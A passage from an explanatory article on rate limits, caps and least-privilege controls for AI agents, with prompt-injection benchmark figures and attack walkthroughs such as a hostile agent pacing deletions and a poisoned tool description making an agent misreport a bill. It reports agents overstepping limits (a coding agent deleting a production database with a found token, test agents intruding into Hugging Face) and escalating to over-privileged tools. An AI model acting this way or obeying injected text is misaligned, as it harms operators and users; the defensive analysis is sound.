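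Suppose an attacker has hijacked the cleanup agent and knows the limit. The attacker deletes 20 workloads at once and then one every three minutes, as each new permit arrives. The webhook never refuses a request, so a rule that stops the agent after three refusals is never triggered. The table compares this with the other cases, using the same illustrative cap and assuming nobody intervenes.

| Agent's behaviour | Deleted after 90 seconds | Deleted after 9 hours |
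|---|---|---|
| No cap | 200 | 200 |
| Cap, agent tries each deletion once | 20 | 20 |
| Cap, agent keeps retrying | 20 | 200 |
| Cap and stop after three refusals, agent keeps retrying | 20 | 20 |
| Cap and stop after three refusals, agent paces itself | 20 | 200 |

The cap limits the pace of a hostile agent as well as a mistaken one. The result after 90 seconds is the same in every row with a cap. With a hostile agent, however, the total is no longer likely to stay near 20, because that depended on the agent either giving up or running into refusals.

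A hostile agent can also do more damage than a faulty one with the same number of deletions. A faulty filter selects workloads without regard to their value, so the first 20 of 200 might contain about a tenth of the total value. An attacker can start with the 20 training jobs that have been running longest, which could cause a much larger loss without exceeding the cap.

An attacker can also switch to another operation. Malhotra wants a limit on every operation that changes something, which would stop an agent from reaching its deletion limit and then overwriting the remaining files at full speed. An admission webhook can't limit reading, however, because requests to read or list resources bypass that stage of Kubernetes, according to iximiuz Labs. A cleanup agent that has made a mistake is unlikely to start copying confidential data when its deletions fail, but an attacker might have hijacked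 an agent specifically to copy that data, in which case a limit on deletions would have no effect.

An attacker who gains the authority to adjust a limit can raise it. Joyner and colleagues recommend building systems that can make changes as fast as anyone might ever need, and then restricting the speed with adjustable limits. This is sensible for recovery, because in an emergency staff can raise the limits and distribute an urgent repair through the system they use every day.

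Joyner and colleagues recommend a limit that nobody can adjust for one case, a counter called an epoch. An epoch only goes up, and some systems use it to decide which credentials or software versions are still valid. An adversary with brief control of the system could push the counter to its maximum and cause lasting damage. The researchers suggest a 64-bit counter with a fixed "backstop rate limit" of one step a second. At that rate, running through all 2⁶⁴ values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, would take about 585 billion years.

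Here a refilling limit is a barrier against any realistically patient attacker, so the friction view is wrong if it means that every rate limit eventually fails against someone who keeps trying. The epoch counter is safe because the harm requires a huge number of steps and legitimate use never needs more than one a second. By contrast, deleting Malhotra's workloads takes only 200 steps, and a cleanup agent has legitimate reasons to delete many of them quickly.

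If the operator cut the delete cap's refill from 20 an hour to two, the patient attacker would need 90 hours to delete all 200 workloads. But the agent could then average only 48 deletions a day, and if the cluster produced 50 finished workloads a day, the cleanup would keep falling behind.

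## The view that the right limit depends on context

The delete cap works poorly because one number has to cover every workload in a namespace, from finished jobs to long training runs. Some engineers and researchers conclude that no single limit suits all actions, and that the limit should depend on what the agent is doing, whose resources it is touching, what the user asked for and what the agent has already done.

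### Fifty deletions an hour in two places

Suppose a company lets its cleanup agent delete at most 50 items in any hour, whether it is working in a scratch area or a shared production area. The scratch area holds 300 copies of test data that the agent made itself, and a script can rebuild each copy in two minutes. The production area holds 40 databases that several teams depend on. An engineer needs three hours to restore a database from its backup, and the restored version lacks everything written since the backup.

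| | Scratch area | Shared production area |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 300 test copies | 40 databases |
| Worst loss in the first hour | 50 copies | All 40 databases |
| Cost of repair | 100 minutes of computer time | 120 hours of engineers' time, plus recent data |
| Effect on legitimate work | Emptying the area takes five hours | None, if teams retire one database a month |

In production, the limit is higher than the number of databases, so the gateway never blocks anything. The same limit delays ordinary work in the scratch area, where mistakes do almost no harm.

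No single limit suits both the scratch area and production. A limit of 300 deletions an hour would let the agent empty the scratch area at once, but production would still have no protection. With a limit of one a day, a faulty agent could delete only one database before the next morning, but emptying the scratch area would take about ten months.

Two separate limits would solve the problem, and Malhotra recommends something similar, with a larger allowance in the caller's own namespace than in a shared one. The webhook he describes already counts deletions by namespace, so it would only need a different limit for each. But a namespace is a rough guide to the value of what it contains. If an engineer leaves a production database in the scratch area for an afternoon, the agent can delete it at the rate allowed there.

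### Whether a mistake shows and whether anyone can reverse it

Malhotra's team also runs a service that switches off unreliable software tests. An agent could use it to skip a test or re-enable one. These are technically nearly the same operation on the same resource, but a mistake in one has very different consequences from a mistake in the other.

If the agent wrongly re-enables a test, the test fails and turns the build red, and someone can easily skip it again. If the agent wrongly skips a test, every check can pass while a bug reaches users. Malhotra calls such pairs asymmetric verbs. He would let agents carry out operations whose failures are obvious but require a person for those whose failures can go unnoticed. In the test service, the agent may re-enable tests, but only the engineer on duty may skip them, and the service records who did it.

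The agent's limit for skipping tests is zero, which is the same as having no permission to skip them. The rule doesn't specify a limit for re-enabling tests. Even obvious failures can be disruptive if there are enough of them, since an agent that re-enabled 500 unreliable tests at once could block every engineer's build.

A loud failure can also be permanent. When the cleanup agent deleted 200 workloads, the deletion was obvious to the engineers, but the unsaved training was lost. Malhotra therefore adds an "undo test" with two conditions. The agent must be able to restore the previous state by itself, and the damage from a mistake must be acceptable. If both hold, the system logs the operation and lets it proceed. Otherwise the operation needs a "second key", meaning approval from someone else, and a record of why that person approved it.

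His example is feature flags, which turn a feature on or off for a chosen group of users. The agent may turn a feature on for everyone in the company's internal test environments, read the bug reports, and turn it off again. It may propose releasing the feature to customers, but the release needs a separate key that the agent doesn't hold.

Malhotra applies the test less strictly to deletions. A running job in another engineer's namespace can't be undeleted, so he wants a person to approve deletions beyond the cap. But deletions below the cap are just as permanent, and he estimates that the cap would have let a few tens through. A strict undo test would require approval for those too. The cap allows some permanent mistakes in return for fewer approvals, which makes sense only if losing a few tens of workloads is tolerable.

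### Limits taken from the user's request

Malhotra's limits are the same for every task, but a user's request often implies a much tighter limit. Someone who asks an agent to email a report to Alice has authorised one recipient and probably one or two messages, whatever the general limit on email.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives an agent's limits from the user's request. The researchers work mainly at Perplexity, an AI search company, and Purdue University. The system treats the request and the descriptions of the agent's tools as trusted, but treats web pages, files and tool results as untrusted because they may contain a prompt injection.

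Before the agent starts, a language model called the Provisioner extracts any constraints stated in the request. A constraint can restrict a value, such as the recipient of an email, a single action ("at most $200 per transfer"), or the total over the whole task ("at most three emails"). An ordinary program, the Risk Monitor, then checks every tool call against these constraints and blocks any that breaks one. A limit on the total doesn't refill while the agent waits, so it is a total cap.

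Most requests don't state how many steps the agent should take, so the system also uses records of similar tasks. It groups past requests into categories and allows an agent only the tools that were used for tasks in the same category. It also sets thresholds at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the number of tokens used.

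The Risk Monitor enforces these thresholds much more gently. When a call would exceed one, the monitor holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. If the agent proposes the call again, it can go ahead. If the threshold for changes starts at ten, an agent that insists each time would face only 12 checks on its way to 1,000 changes. The thresholds therefore slow an insistent agent without stopping it, whereas a total stated in the request is a firm limit for that task.

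Du and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without a defence and then with RATION.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7 → 16.5 | 65.7 → 69.1 | 80.7 → 80.4 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7 → 1.4 | 55.1 → 57.3 | 68.3 → 63.3 |
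| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 62.5 → 0.0 | 58.2 → 76.9 | 86.0 → 83.6 |
| ASB, GPT-4.1 | 46.8 → 0.0 | 47.5 → 59.0 | 77.8 → 80.0 |

The near-zero figures come from GPT-4.1, an older model. The researchers chose it partly because GPT-5.4 without any defence already resisted nearly every attack on AgentDyn and AgentDojo. DTap is the better guide to newer models, and one attack in six still succeeded on it.

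The DTap results support limits over blanket removal of tools. A defence that gave the agent only a fixed set of tools, chosen based on the request, cut successful attacks further than RATION did, to 11.2%. But the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack, compared with 69.1% under RATION.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. In DTap's telecom tasks, the attack success rate fell from 42.3% to 6.4%, but in its medical tasks it fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%. In coding it fell from 69.7% to 35.3%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 97.5% to 85.4%. Du and colleagues note that the monitor has less structure to check when a tool accepts free-form commands, which may explain part of the coding result.

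They also switched on the controls one group at a time, which gives some idea of how much the counting contributes. On AgentDyn, constraints on single calls cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. The rate fell to 9.1% when the totals from the request were added, then to 5.9% with the list of permitted tools and 1.4% with the thresholds. In the telecom tasks, constraints on single calls cut the rate from 42.3% to 17.2%. The totals lowered it to 14.7% and the tool list to 6.4%, while the thresholds made no difference. So totals can add a good deal, but most of the reduction in both cases came from checking what a single call does.

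Attackers who knew how the system worked did better. In the telecom tasks, two automated methods that rewrote the planted text after each failure succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of cases. All of the successful attacks changed a tool's description. In one, the attacker added a false billing rule to the description of a bill-lookup tool. The agent made the correct call, received a bill of $75.89, and told the user it was $80. No limit on calls could have prevented this, since the agent needed only the one call it was supposed to make. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, both methods succeeded in 1.2% of cases.

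### A price for holding power

RATION's constraints, apart from the thresholds, stay fixed once the task begins. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a system that gives each new permission a cost that depends on what the agent already holds and has recently requested. Nobody has yet built or tested the system. The researchers illustrate it with a short simulation, using settings they chose to make its behaviour visible.

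An agent starts with a baseline, a small set of permissions that it always holds. Its owner also defines an envelope, the largest set it may hold without a policy change. The agent can obtain a permission outside the baseline but within the envelope by drawing on a budget. A credential issuer outside the agent keeps the budget and grants the permissions.

The amount a permission takes from the agent's budget depends first on its power, with a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The issuer then multiplies this weight by a factor for how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In the example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them out. With one of these three properties, the factor is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, it is 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3. Adding the third would make the amount infinite, so the ceiling applies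 and the issuer refuses the permission however much budget remains. A property counts for the rest of the session, even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the agent may still retain what it read.

Repeated requests also raise the price. Every recent request, including a refused one, adds a surcharge to the next, and the surcharge halves every 30 minutes. Writing h for the surcharge factor, w for the weight and s for the factor for closeness to the ceiling, the cost is:

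cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over the extra permissions held)

Read permissions expire after at most 60 minutes, and write permissions after at most 20. The budget works like a token bucket that holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws every extra permission. If the agent makes a request that needs more units than remain, the issuer asks the owner.

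The issuer also shows these prices to the planner, the part of the agent that chooses its next action. In the simulation, an agent has to fix a failing build. It pays 1.5 units a minute to read the code for six minutes, then about 14 units a minute to read and write for another six, and then returns both permissions. This costs 93 units in total, whereas requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

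In another run, an attacker's planted instruction tells the agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and the rate at which it uses its budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget is too small for the ninth repository, and the owner receives a single question covering 22 requests. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight repositories it had obtained, but it had held each for 11 to 18 minutes, easily long enough to read them. It was the ceiling that stopped the publication, by blocking the agent's attempts to publish because its session had already combined untrusted input with private data.

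The budget limits exposure, which is the weight of the extra permissions multiplied by the time the agent holds them. Over a period T, exposure cannot exceed b + rT (the same bound as for a token bucket) plus anything the owner adds. In an hour, that is at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units before any additions. Parkinson and colleagues warn that limiting exposure does not limit harm, because an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. They recommend the ceiling, or approval of each use, for anything irreversible.

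For the same reason, a company using their budget would still need a rate limit on actions. The agent uses up part of the budget for each minute of write access, whether it changes one file in that minute or thousands.

### Whether agents respond to the price

Prices can steer an agent only if its planner takes them into account. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of this idea by showing eight models how powerful each tool was. The models had no budget and could ignore the information.

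They used 544 scenarios from a public benchmark. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It has three standard tools that go through the normal personnel system and three more powerful ones, such as one that edits the employee database directly. Any of the six can make the change. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error and a second call succeeds, so the agent never needs a powerful tool.

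Each model ran every scenario under five conditions: no extra information, an instruction to follow least privilege, a label on each tool giving its privilege type and a cost from 1 to 10, both the instruction and the labels, and an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time. The irrelevant label tests whether any extra text would have the same effect. The table gives results for the five larger models as percentages of scenarios. "Early escalation" means using a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones, and "safe completion" means finishing without a powerful tool.

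| Model | Early escalation: no information | Labels | Labels and instruction | Safe completion: no information | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

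The labels alone cut early escalation by half or more on four of these models, while the irrelevant labels didn't reduce it on any. But safe completion barely changed, except on Kimi. The models mostly tried all three standard tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. DeepSeek used powerful tools more often with the labels (71.3% of scenarios) than without them (62.9%).

Adding the instruction helped much more, probably because it tells the model to retry at the same level of privilege. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction alone led to even higher rates of safe completion, 68.9% and 30.0% respectively. Claude's totals are low because it often reported the errors and stopped, which is cautious but counts as a failure under this measure.

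Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it. Labels may help less in real systems, because those in the experiment perfectly separated standard tools from powerful ones in every scenario. The experiment also doesn't show whether a planner would behave differently if it lost permissions for overspending, as it would under elastic least privilege.

Malhotra similarly reports that one instruction in his agent's context files works about 80% of the time, and he uses a proxy outside the agent to enforce the hard limits.

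### The cost to legitimate work

Any limit will sometimes block legitimate work, and agents are especially prone to this because they work in bursts. Zuplo, which sells software for managing web services, describes an agent that makes fifty calls in ten seconds and then makes none for an hour. A limit of ten calls a minute would interrupt its work. Raising the limit to fifty a minute would let the burst through, but would also let a runaway agent make 3,000 calls an hour.

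A token bucket handles this pattern better. With a burst of 50 and a refill of 50 an hour, the agent can make its 50 calls at once, but never more than 100 in any hour. This works when the operator knows how large the bursts are, but it doesn't help with a task much larger than usual, such as moving a company's files to a new system.

Limits based on past behaviour have the same weakness. If a threshold sits at the 95th percentile, about one harmless task in twenty will exceed it, and RATION has three such thresholds. If these were hard limits, they would stop a noticeable share of harmless tasks. Because the agent can insist, task completion without an attack fell by no more than five percentage points on any of the four benchmarks, but the same lenience lets a persistent attacker continue.

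A refusal can also make an agent behave worse. Du and colleagues tested agents whose web requests met the standard error for exceeding a rate limit. Without a defence, 11.1% of runs became unsafe, for example because the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In the experiment with labelled tools, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when nothing failed. When the standard tools returned errors, the models escalated early to a powerful tool in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios. Those errors were temporary faults, but an agent might respond similarly to a rate limit. A company that limits the ordinary tool should therefore make sure the agent can't switch to a more powerful one.

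### Who supplies the context, and who can check it

A limit that depends on context can be no better than the information used to set it. If the Provisioner twice fails to produce valid constraints, RATION continues without any constraints from the request. A vague request has much the same effect. If someone asks an agent to clear out old workloads without giving a number, the Provisioner doesn't add one, so only the looser thresholds and the list of permitted tools remain.

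An attacker can also supply false context, as the altered tool descriptions showed. Under elastic least privilege, a tool wrongly labelled as having no outside channel could let an agent complete the forbidden combination. Visible prices might even help a hijacked agent, which could infer from a high price that a resource is sensitive.

Both groups of researchers reduce this risk by taking context from places the agent can't change. The Provisioner reads the request before the agent opens any web page, and the issuer uses its own record of what the agent has held. This doesn't help if a trusted person has mislabelled a tool or a storage area.

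A fixed number is also easier to audit. An auditor who reads "50 an hour" can work out the most an agent could have done in any period. With a context-dependent limit, the auditor would need the time of every earlier request, the session's properties and the remaining budget to explain why the issuer refused the ninth repository.

RATION's results suggest that fine distinctions between tasks may not be worth much trouble. When Du and colleagues replaced the thresholds and tool lists for each category of task with one set for a whole domain, successful attacks rose only from 6.4% to 7.5% in the telecom tasks and from 1.4% to 2.1% on AgentDyn. Agents completed slightly more tasks under attack. Both versions still took constraints from the request, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of dropping those constraints.

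A company can get most of both advantages by setting a few fixed maximums and letting context lower them but never raise them. In the earlier example, it might allow 300 deletions an hour in the scratch area and one a day in production, which a person must approve. An auditor can check those numbers without knowing the agent's tasks. If a user asks the agent to delete the three oldest test copies, the limit for that task drops to three. If the Provisioner misreads three as thirty, the agent can delete at most 27 extra copies, which the script can rebuild in 54 minutes.

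## How many actions the harm takes

Losing 27 test copies is a mild accident because each wrong deletion adds only two minutes of repair. Other harms don't build up in small steps like this, and the number of actions it takes to cause a harm largely determines what a rate limit can do about it.

An agent that may send twenty emails an hour can do harm with them in at least three ways. It can send one message with the customer database attached, and the limit makes no difference. It can send a false price to thousands of customers, and the limit restricts how many receive it each hour. Or it can ask one colleague after another for a password until somebody sends one, and the limit only slows this down.

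### One action is enough

In April 2026 (24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations and vehicles. The agent needed only one API call (a request from one program to another), according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The same call deleted the backups, and a 30-hour outage followed.

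PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for every kind of operation. The volume turned out to contain the live database.

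Crane complains that Railway had no confirmation step, no narrower tokens, and no rate limit or cooldown for destructive operations. A confirmation step or a narrower token could have prevented the loss, but a rate limit could have done so only by forbidding deletions altogether. In the token bucket described earlier, the burst b must be at least 1 for the agent to delete anything. The agent needed only one call to cause the loss, so even a limit of one deletion a year would have let it through.

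A lower limit gives an agent fewer opportunities to make a catastrophic mistake. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 destroys a vital database. An agent that makes 10,000 deletions a year will cause one such loss a year on average, whereas an agent limited to 1,000 will cause one every ten years. But the company also loses 90% of the legitimate deletions, and each catastrophic loss is as large as before. The reduction disappears if an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker can delete the vital database first.

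The cooldown that Crane wanted might have helped if it came between the request and the deletion, giving someone time to cancel. A cooldown between one deletion and the next is a rate limit, so it would not have affected the first deletion. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API that the agent used did not. Railway has added the delay to the API and recovered PocketOS's database, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident.

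Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says that nobody could limit them by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the right choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. If the token had worked only for web domains, as PocketOS intended, the agent's call would have failed however often it tried.

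Companies can sometimes break a harmful action into smaller ones. If an agent can pay a supplier any amount, one payment can empty the account. If the bank refuses any payment from the agent above $500, emptying a $1 million account takes at least 2,000 payments, and limiting how often the agent can pay starts to matter. This doesn't work for a password or a trade secret, because a single email can leak it.

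### Each action adds to the harm

Payments of limited size are an example of harm that accumulates, as were the 200 workloads that Malhotra's agent deleted. If each payment is at most m dollars, and the agent's payments pass through a token bucket, then:

loss in time T ≤ m × (b + rT)

Suppose an agent can make 20 payments at once and 20 more each hour, with a maximum of $500 each. If it starts paying false invoices, it can make 40 payments in the first hour, and the company can lose $20,000. If nobody notices for 60 hours, from 6 p.m. on Friday until 6 a.m. on Monday, the agent can make 20 + 20 × 60 = 1,220 payments, and the company can lose $610,000. A total cap of 40 payments would limit the loss to $20,000 even if nobody checked for a month, but the agent would also be unable to pay genuine invoices after its fortieth payment.

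A company can also use the formula to work out how soon it must stop the agent. If it can afford to lose $50,000, it can tolerate 100 false payments. Under the limit, the agent needs at least (100 − 20)/20 = 4 hours to make that many, so stopping it within four hours keeps the loss within $50,000.

Bulk email is similar, except that the messages don't all do the same amount of harm. Suppose the email agent starts sending a false price to 10,000 customers in the evening. With a burst of 20 and a refill of 20 an hour, it can reach 260 of them, or 2.6%, in twelve hours. If the harm is that each recipient may insist on the false price, the limit prevents nearly all of it overnight. If the main harm is embarrassment, one customer who posts the message online may cause most of it, so keeping the message from the other 9,740 matters much less.

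Sometimes the first few actions do no harm. Suppose a storage system keeps five copies of every file and replaces any missing copy within a day. The agent may delete two copies of a file at once and one more each day. The only copies missing at any moment are those it deleted within the past day, which number at most 2 + 1 = 3. At least two copies always remain, so the file survives however long the agent keeps deleting. In general, if the system repairs each deletion within a time D, the number of unrepaired deletions never exceeds b + rD, so a refilling limit bounds the harm permanently. It doesn't permanently bound the loss from the false payments unless the company recovers the money as fast as the agent spends it.

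Harm can also start with one action and grow. Abdelwahab says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent "tends to keep going" and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. This is a general observation, and he gives no figures. A rate limit that couldn't have prevented the first deletion could still restrict the damage from an agent's attempted repairs.

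### Many attempts for one success

Guessing a password is different again, because failed guesses do no harm and one correct guess may do all of it. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that p stays the same whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

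1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100. The table gives other values.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A defender who makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed gains very little if the attacker can make ten times as many, so a control that stops 99% of attempts may be inadequate against software.

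The average number of attempts also has a simple form. Call it E. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves them where they started, with another E attempts to go on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each attempt costs c and the limit allows r attempts an hour, then on average:

cost of a success = c/p

time to a success = 1/(pr)

If each attempt costs five cents and has a 1% chance of success, and the limit is 20 attempts an hour, a success costs an attacker $5 and takes five hours on average, or slightly less if the attacker can begin with a burst. Halving the limit to 10 an hour doubles the time to ten hours, but the cost is still $5 because the attacker needs the same number of attempts. Reducing the chance of success to 0.1% raises the cost to $50 and the time to 50 hours at the original limit. To make attacks more expensive,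 a defender has to lower the chance of success or raise the cost of each attempt.

A refilling limit doesn't reduce the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding, which approaches 100% whenever each attempt's chance of success, p, is above zero. A cap on the total number of attempts does reduce it. If the attacker can make only K attempts, the chance of a success is at most Kp, even if the attempts influence each other, provided that none has more than a chance p of succeeding. A cap therefore works only when each attempt is already very unlikely to succeed. If p is 1%, for example, a defender who wants the overall risk below 0.1% can't allow even one attempt.

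### Ten guesses at a PIN

A four-digit PIN, for example, has 10,000 possible codes. If the owner chose one at random and the device allows ten wrong guesses in total, a thief has a 10 in 10,000 chance, or 0.1%, of guessing it. Keeping the device longer doesn't improve that chance, because the limit is on total guesses.

Now suppose the device instead allows ten guesses every hour. The thief can try all 10,000 codes in 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, and will find the right one after about three weeks on average. In the first hour, the two limits give the same protection.

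By crossing off codes that have failed, the thief is certain to succeed within 10,000 guesses. The formula for independent attempts, with a 0.01% chance of success on each guess, would give a probability of only 63%. Obvious codes take fewer guesses to find, since the thief will try the common ones first.

NIST, the US standards agency, has a rule that matches the version with ten guesses in total, in the chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). A PIN that unlocks a login device must have at least four characters, and the device may allow no more than 10 consecutive failed attempts. After that, the user needs a different device or method to log in. NIST recommends at least six characters, which would cut the thief's chance of guessing a random numeric PIN to one in 100,000.

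For passwords and one-time codes sent to a server, NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. The service must then disable that way of logging in, and the owner has to link it to the account again before using it. NIST says this limit balances the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. 100 guesses at a six-digit code have about a 0.01% chance of success.

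Waiting doesn't restore the allowance, so these are total caps, but they count only consecutive failures. NIST recommends resetting the count when the owner logs in successfully, so the cap limits the guesses between two successful logins rather than over the life of the account. When a service sends a short code to someone's phone, NIST says that generating a new code must not reset the count, so an attacker can't get more guesses by requesting new codes.

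Version 4 of OWASP's application security standard used the same number in a weaker rule, *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, which allows at most 100 failed attempts an hour on one account. An attacker who used the full allowance could try every four-digit PIN in just over four days and every six-digit PIN in about 14 months.

The hourly limit is enough to protect a long password. NIST requires at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection. Even 15 random lowercase letters allow about 1.7 × 10²¹ possibilities, and trying them all at 100 an hour would take nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ years. As with Google's epoch counter, the refilling limit is a barrier because the harm takes so many steps. The limit is no longer a barrier if the owner chooses a password near the top of an attacker's list, so NIST requires services to reject common and compromised passwords.

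Total caps are less popular than their strength might suggest, because anyone can lock out an account's owner by deliberately failing to log in. Another NIST standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary for this reason. A temporary lockout restores the allowance after a while, so a service that uses one allows more guesses in total to keep its users' accounts available.

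A login limit can count only failed guesses, because the server checks each guess and a legitimate user rarely gets a password wrong 100 times in a row. It is hard to limit an agent's other work the same way, because an agent writing software may see hundreds of failed tests in a normal day. Counting refused permissions would be closer to the login rule, as in Anthropic's auto mode, where three denials in a row stop the agent.

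### Repeated prompt injections

Prompt injection also gives an attacker many attempts, since each email or web page the agent reads can contain new planted instructions. Developers publish system cards that describe a model's tests and safeguards, including how well it resists prompt injection. Some cards give the attacker's success rate after several attempts as well as after one.

The table compares some of these results with what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Those for the two newer models come from the Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

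| Model | Number of attempts (k) | Success with one attempt | Success within k attempts | Formula's prediction for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

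The success rate for a single attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker. Opus 4.5 resisted more than 95% of single attempts, yet most attackers with 100 attempts got through. But the chance of at least one success rises more slowly than the formula predicts, and after 100 or 200 attempts it is far below the prediction.

A likely reason is that the targets vary. Suppose a model resists every attempt in nine scenarios out of ten, and fails half the time in the tenth. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, but even 100 attempts per scenario would succeed only in the tenth. If each attempt instead had an independent 5% chance in every scenario, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time.

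In that example, a limit on attempts would make little difference. If an operator's agent works in the vulnerable scenario, the first attempt has an even chance of succeeding, and other operators don't need a limit. Real models probably fall between this example and the formula, so an operator who knows only the average can't tell how much protection a cap of, say, ten attempts would give a particular agent.

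An attacker's chance of success also depends heavily on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. With the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company that can move a task into the restricted environment would probably gain more from doing so than from reducing the number of attempts.

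Newer models resist attacks better, though the results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 come from different tests. According to TechFeed, the 15-attempt benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. On the newer benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model not made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called that model its most robust yet on the external benchmark.

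In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside content, 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that this isn't the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how many attempts an attacker makes and whether the hijacked agent can do anything harmful.

A run of failed attacks doesn't prove safety either. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses a test in which 6,000 attempts failed, and warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 0.05% per attempt. At that rate, another 6,000 attempts by equally skilled attackers would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

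Limiting how often an agent acts wouldn't reduce the number of injection attempts it encounters. An agent that may send only one email a day can still read 200, and each may contain an injection. Limiting how many emails it reads would help, but the limit would have to cover ordinary correspondence too. A login server can count only failed attempts, but the agent's operator can't, because a failed injection may look like any other email the agent ignored.

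The damage a successful injection can do then depends on the agent's permissions. If the hijacked agent can send false payments of up to $500, a limit on payments still restricts the loss. But if it can delete a database in one call, one successful injection is enough to destroy the data. Willison advises against putting an agent into production where an injection could cause irreversible damage, although he accepts that newer models have made such attacks much harder.

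### 17,600 actions in four and a half days

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows how many actions can fail without stopping such an attack. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts.

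The roughly 17,600 actions that investigators reconstructed averaged 2.7 a minute. A limit of ten a minute would allow nearly four times as many.

The number of actions varied a good deal around the average. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day.

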